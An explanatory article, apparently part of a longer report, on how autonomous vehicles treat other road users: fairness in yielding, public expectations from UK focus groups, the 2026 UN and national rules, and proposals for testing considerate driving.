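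Other differences in treatment would be unfair. In some American studies, human drivers yielded less often to Black or older pedestrians, and an AV trained on recordings of human drivers could reproduce this pattern without its developers intending it. Developers can check for this by comparing how often the AV yields to different groups at the same crossings. No single pedestrian would notice a difference of a few percentage points, but over millions of encounters it would affect many people.

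An AV that adapts to other drivers' personalities raises a similar problem. The method in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* estimates how selfish each driver is from the way they drive, then plans around it. Using these estimates reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%, which could help prevent collisions. But the AV would wait for drivers it predicts will push in and go ahead of those it predicts will yield, so considerate people would spend more time waiting. An AV has to brake for a driver who is about to hit it, but it could avoid adding to the unfairness by using the estimates only to prevent crashes and following the usual order when there is time.

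### What people expect

People in the Bristol focus groups wanted AVs to follow the rules more strictly than human drivers do, but worried that this would bring traffic to a halt. Ricci and colleagues spoke to 65 people in eight groups in 2018, shortly after two fatal crashes in the United States, one involving a Tesla on autopilot and the other an Uber test car. They used pictures from the Highway Code to start the discussions.

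Cyclists were especially hopeful about AVs. Several said that drivers rarely left them as much room as the Highway Code recommends, and that they would feel safer if every AV did. A group of female cyclists wanted all lorries and white vans to become driverless. Participants generally expected the same rules to apply to every make of AV, and one man said he didn't trust car companies to decide whom a car should protect in a crash.

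Participants worried about gridlock in every discussion about pedestrians. They imagined people wandering into the road because they knew AVs would stop, and someone thought protesters could use this to block traffic. One man predicted that he would pull out in front of AVs because they would stop and "there is no one to yell at me". He gave both of the usual explanations for treating AVs worse, which are that people trust the brakes and have nobody to offend. Others thought the cars' cameras would discourage serious rule-breaking.

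Participants disagreed on how to prevent this. Some suggested fining jaywalkers or channelling pedestrians to particular crossings, which would make walking less convenient for the sake of the cars. Others wanted AVs to be more assertive. One man pointed out that drivers take small risks to edge out of busy junctions, and that an AV biased towards safety might wait there "for two days". Another replied that engineers could program in some tolerance for risk. So even people who want AVs to obey the Highway Code may not want them to be as cautious as possible.

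The participants were mostly well-educated, white and middle-aged. They were discussing cars they had never encountered, so their answers are better evidence of what people value than of how they would behave.

In the golf-cart survey, most people who imagined being a pedestrian with the cart stuck behind them said they would move aside, while most who imagined being a passenger thought the cart should stay behind the pedestrian until there was room to overtake. Each group was therefore prepared to let the other go first, though the pedestrians had reasons besides courtesy. Many said they felt anxious about being followed or feared being hit, and only two mentioned the cart's right of way.

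Passengers also disliked the idea of the cart asking a crowd to let it through. They trusted it less when it did this than when it followed the flow, and considered the request more dangerous and less appropriate. Displaying requests for courtesy on AVs might therefore persuade some drivers, but it could make the AV's own passengers uncomfortable. On a road, though, an AV can't always follow the flow, because somebody has to go first at a junction.

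### The rules in late 2026

Two kinds of law affect how AVs treat people. Traffic law governs who has priority, and vehicle law governs which cars a manufacturer may put on the road. Most of the recent change has been in vehicle law.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It will apply in all countries that have signed the underlying agreement, except those that object or opt out (United Nations notice, 2026).

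The forum also adopted a parallel regulation under a different agreement, which the United States has signed. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each signatory is expected to start bringing some or all of the regulation into national law. It doesn't automatically change American rules.

The UN regulation bars AVs from unreasonably disrupting traffic. A strict reading of that clause could make AVs even more timid, because almost any assertive move makes someone else slow down. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises guidance that the United Kingdom proposed to prevent that reading. Under the proposal, an AV may join from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. The guidance isn't final, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a vote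 is expected in March.

That approach seems sensible, but it leaves engineers to judge matters of degree. For example, an AV that waits ten seconds for a gap is behaving normally, but it probably isn't if it waits two minutes while ten cars queue behind it.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to pass tests and provide documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to its occupants or other road users. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Both sets of rules focus mainly on safety, which does not ensure that a car will be considerate.

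Britain's Highway Code says drivers must not drive "without reasonable consideration for other road users". But much of its guidance on pedestrians and cyclists uses "should" rather than "must", and Ricci and colleagues ask how an AV ought to interpret this. An AV that treats every "should" as a "must" will be far more polite than the drivers around it, most of whom don't stop for pedestrians waiting at a side road. If it copies those drivers, it will ignore advice written to protect pedestrians. AVs should follow the advice here, because pedestrians would gain most from it and an occasional stop at a side road causes little delay.

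Britain's law commissions also asked the public whether AVs should ever be allowed to break the rules, for example by mounting the pavement or edging through a group of pedestrians. The answers were very mixed. Edging forward can be the only way through a crowd, but it is hard to reconcile with courtesy because it works by making people fear the car will hit them.

In the United States, states and cities write most traffic law, so the federal proposal on marker lamps wouldn't affect who has priority. China's Road Traffic Safety Law requires drivers to slow down at pedestrian crossings and stop for people already on them. An AV that follows this rule still needs a policy for people waiting at the kerb.

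### Testing how an AV treats people

Current approval tests are poorly suited to finding out whether an AV is considerate, according to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. People regularly let others go first and anticipate unpredictable moves, but regulators don't yet require AVs to do the same or test whether they do. In *Social driving behavior in automated driving*, a report summarised by the driver-safety company eDriving, SWOV's researchers warn that an AV without these skills could block traffic, confuse people or even cause crashes.

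They looked at virtual simulations, road trials and monitoring of vehicles already in service. All three can miss problems in how an AV deals with people, because the test conditions are narrow or the system relies on reports after something has gone wrong. For example, a self-driving car stopped for a family who had waved it on. Nobody was hurt, so a system that records only crashes would miss the fault, and so could a simulation in which pedestrians never wave.

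This matters more under the new UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in service. This approach makes sense because no fixed list of tests could cover everything that happens on a street. But a manufacturer that isn't required to look for social mistakes has little reason to include them in its safety case.

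SWOV's researchers want clearer definitions of social driving, simulators with better models of human behaviour, and earlier checks for problems. Useful measures could include how long an AV takes to accept an offer to go first, how often it makes someone with priority brake, and how often people set off at the same time as the AV because they misread it. Regulators should look at these together, because an AV that never goes first would do well on the braking measure but badly on accepting offers.

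The simulated people also need to vary. An AV tested only with patient drivers might get stuck in a city where people push in, and one tested only with aggressive drivers might never learn to go when another driver lets it. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation's response, calls for attention to how AVs interact with conventional vehicles, and for regulators to update the rules as evidence comes in from real roads. That would require companies to record awkward encounters as well as crashes, and to share those records with regulators.
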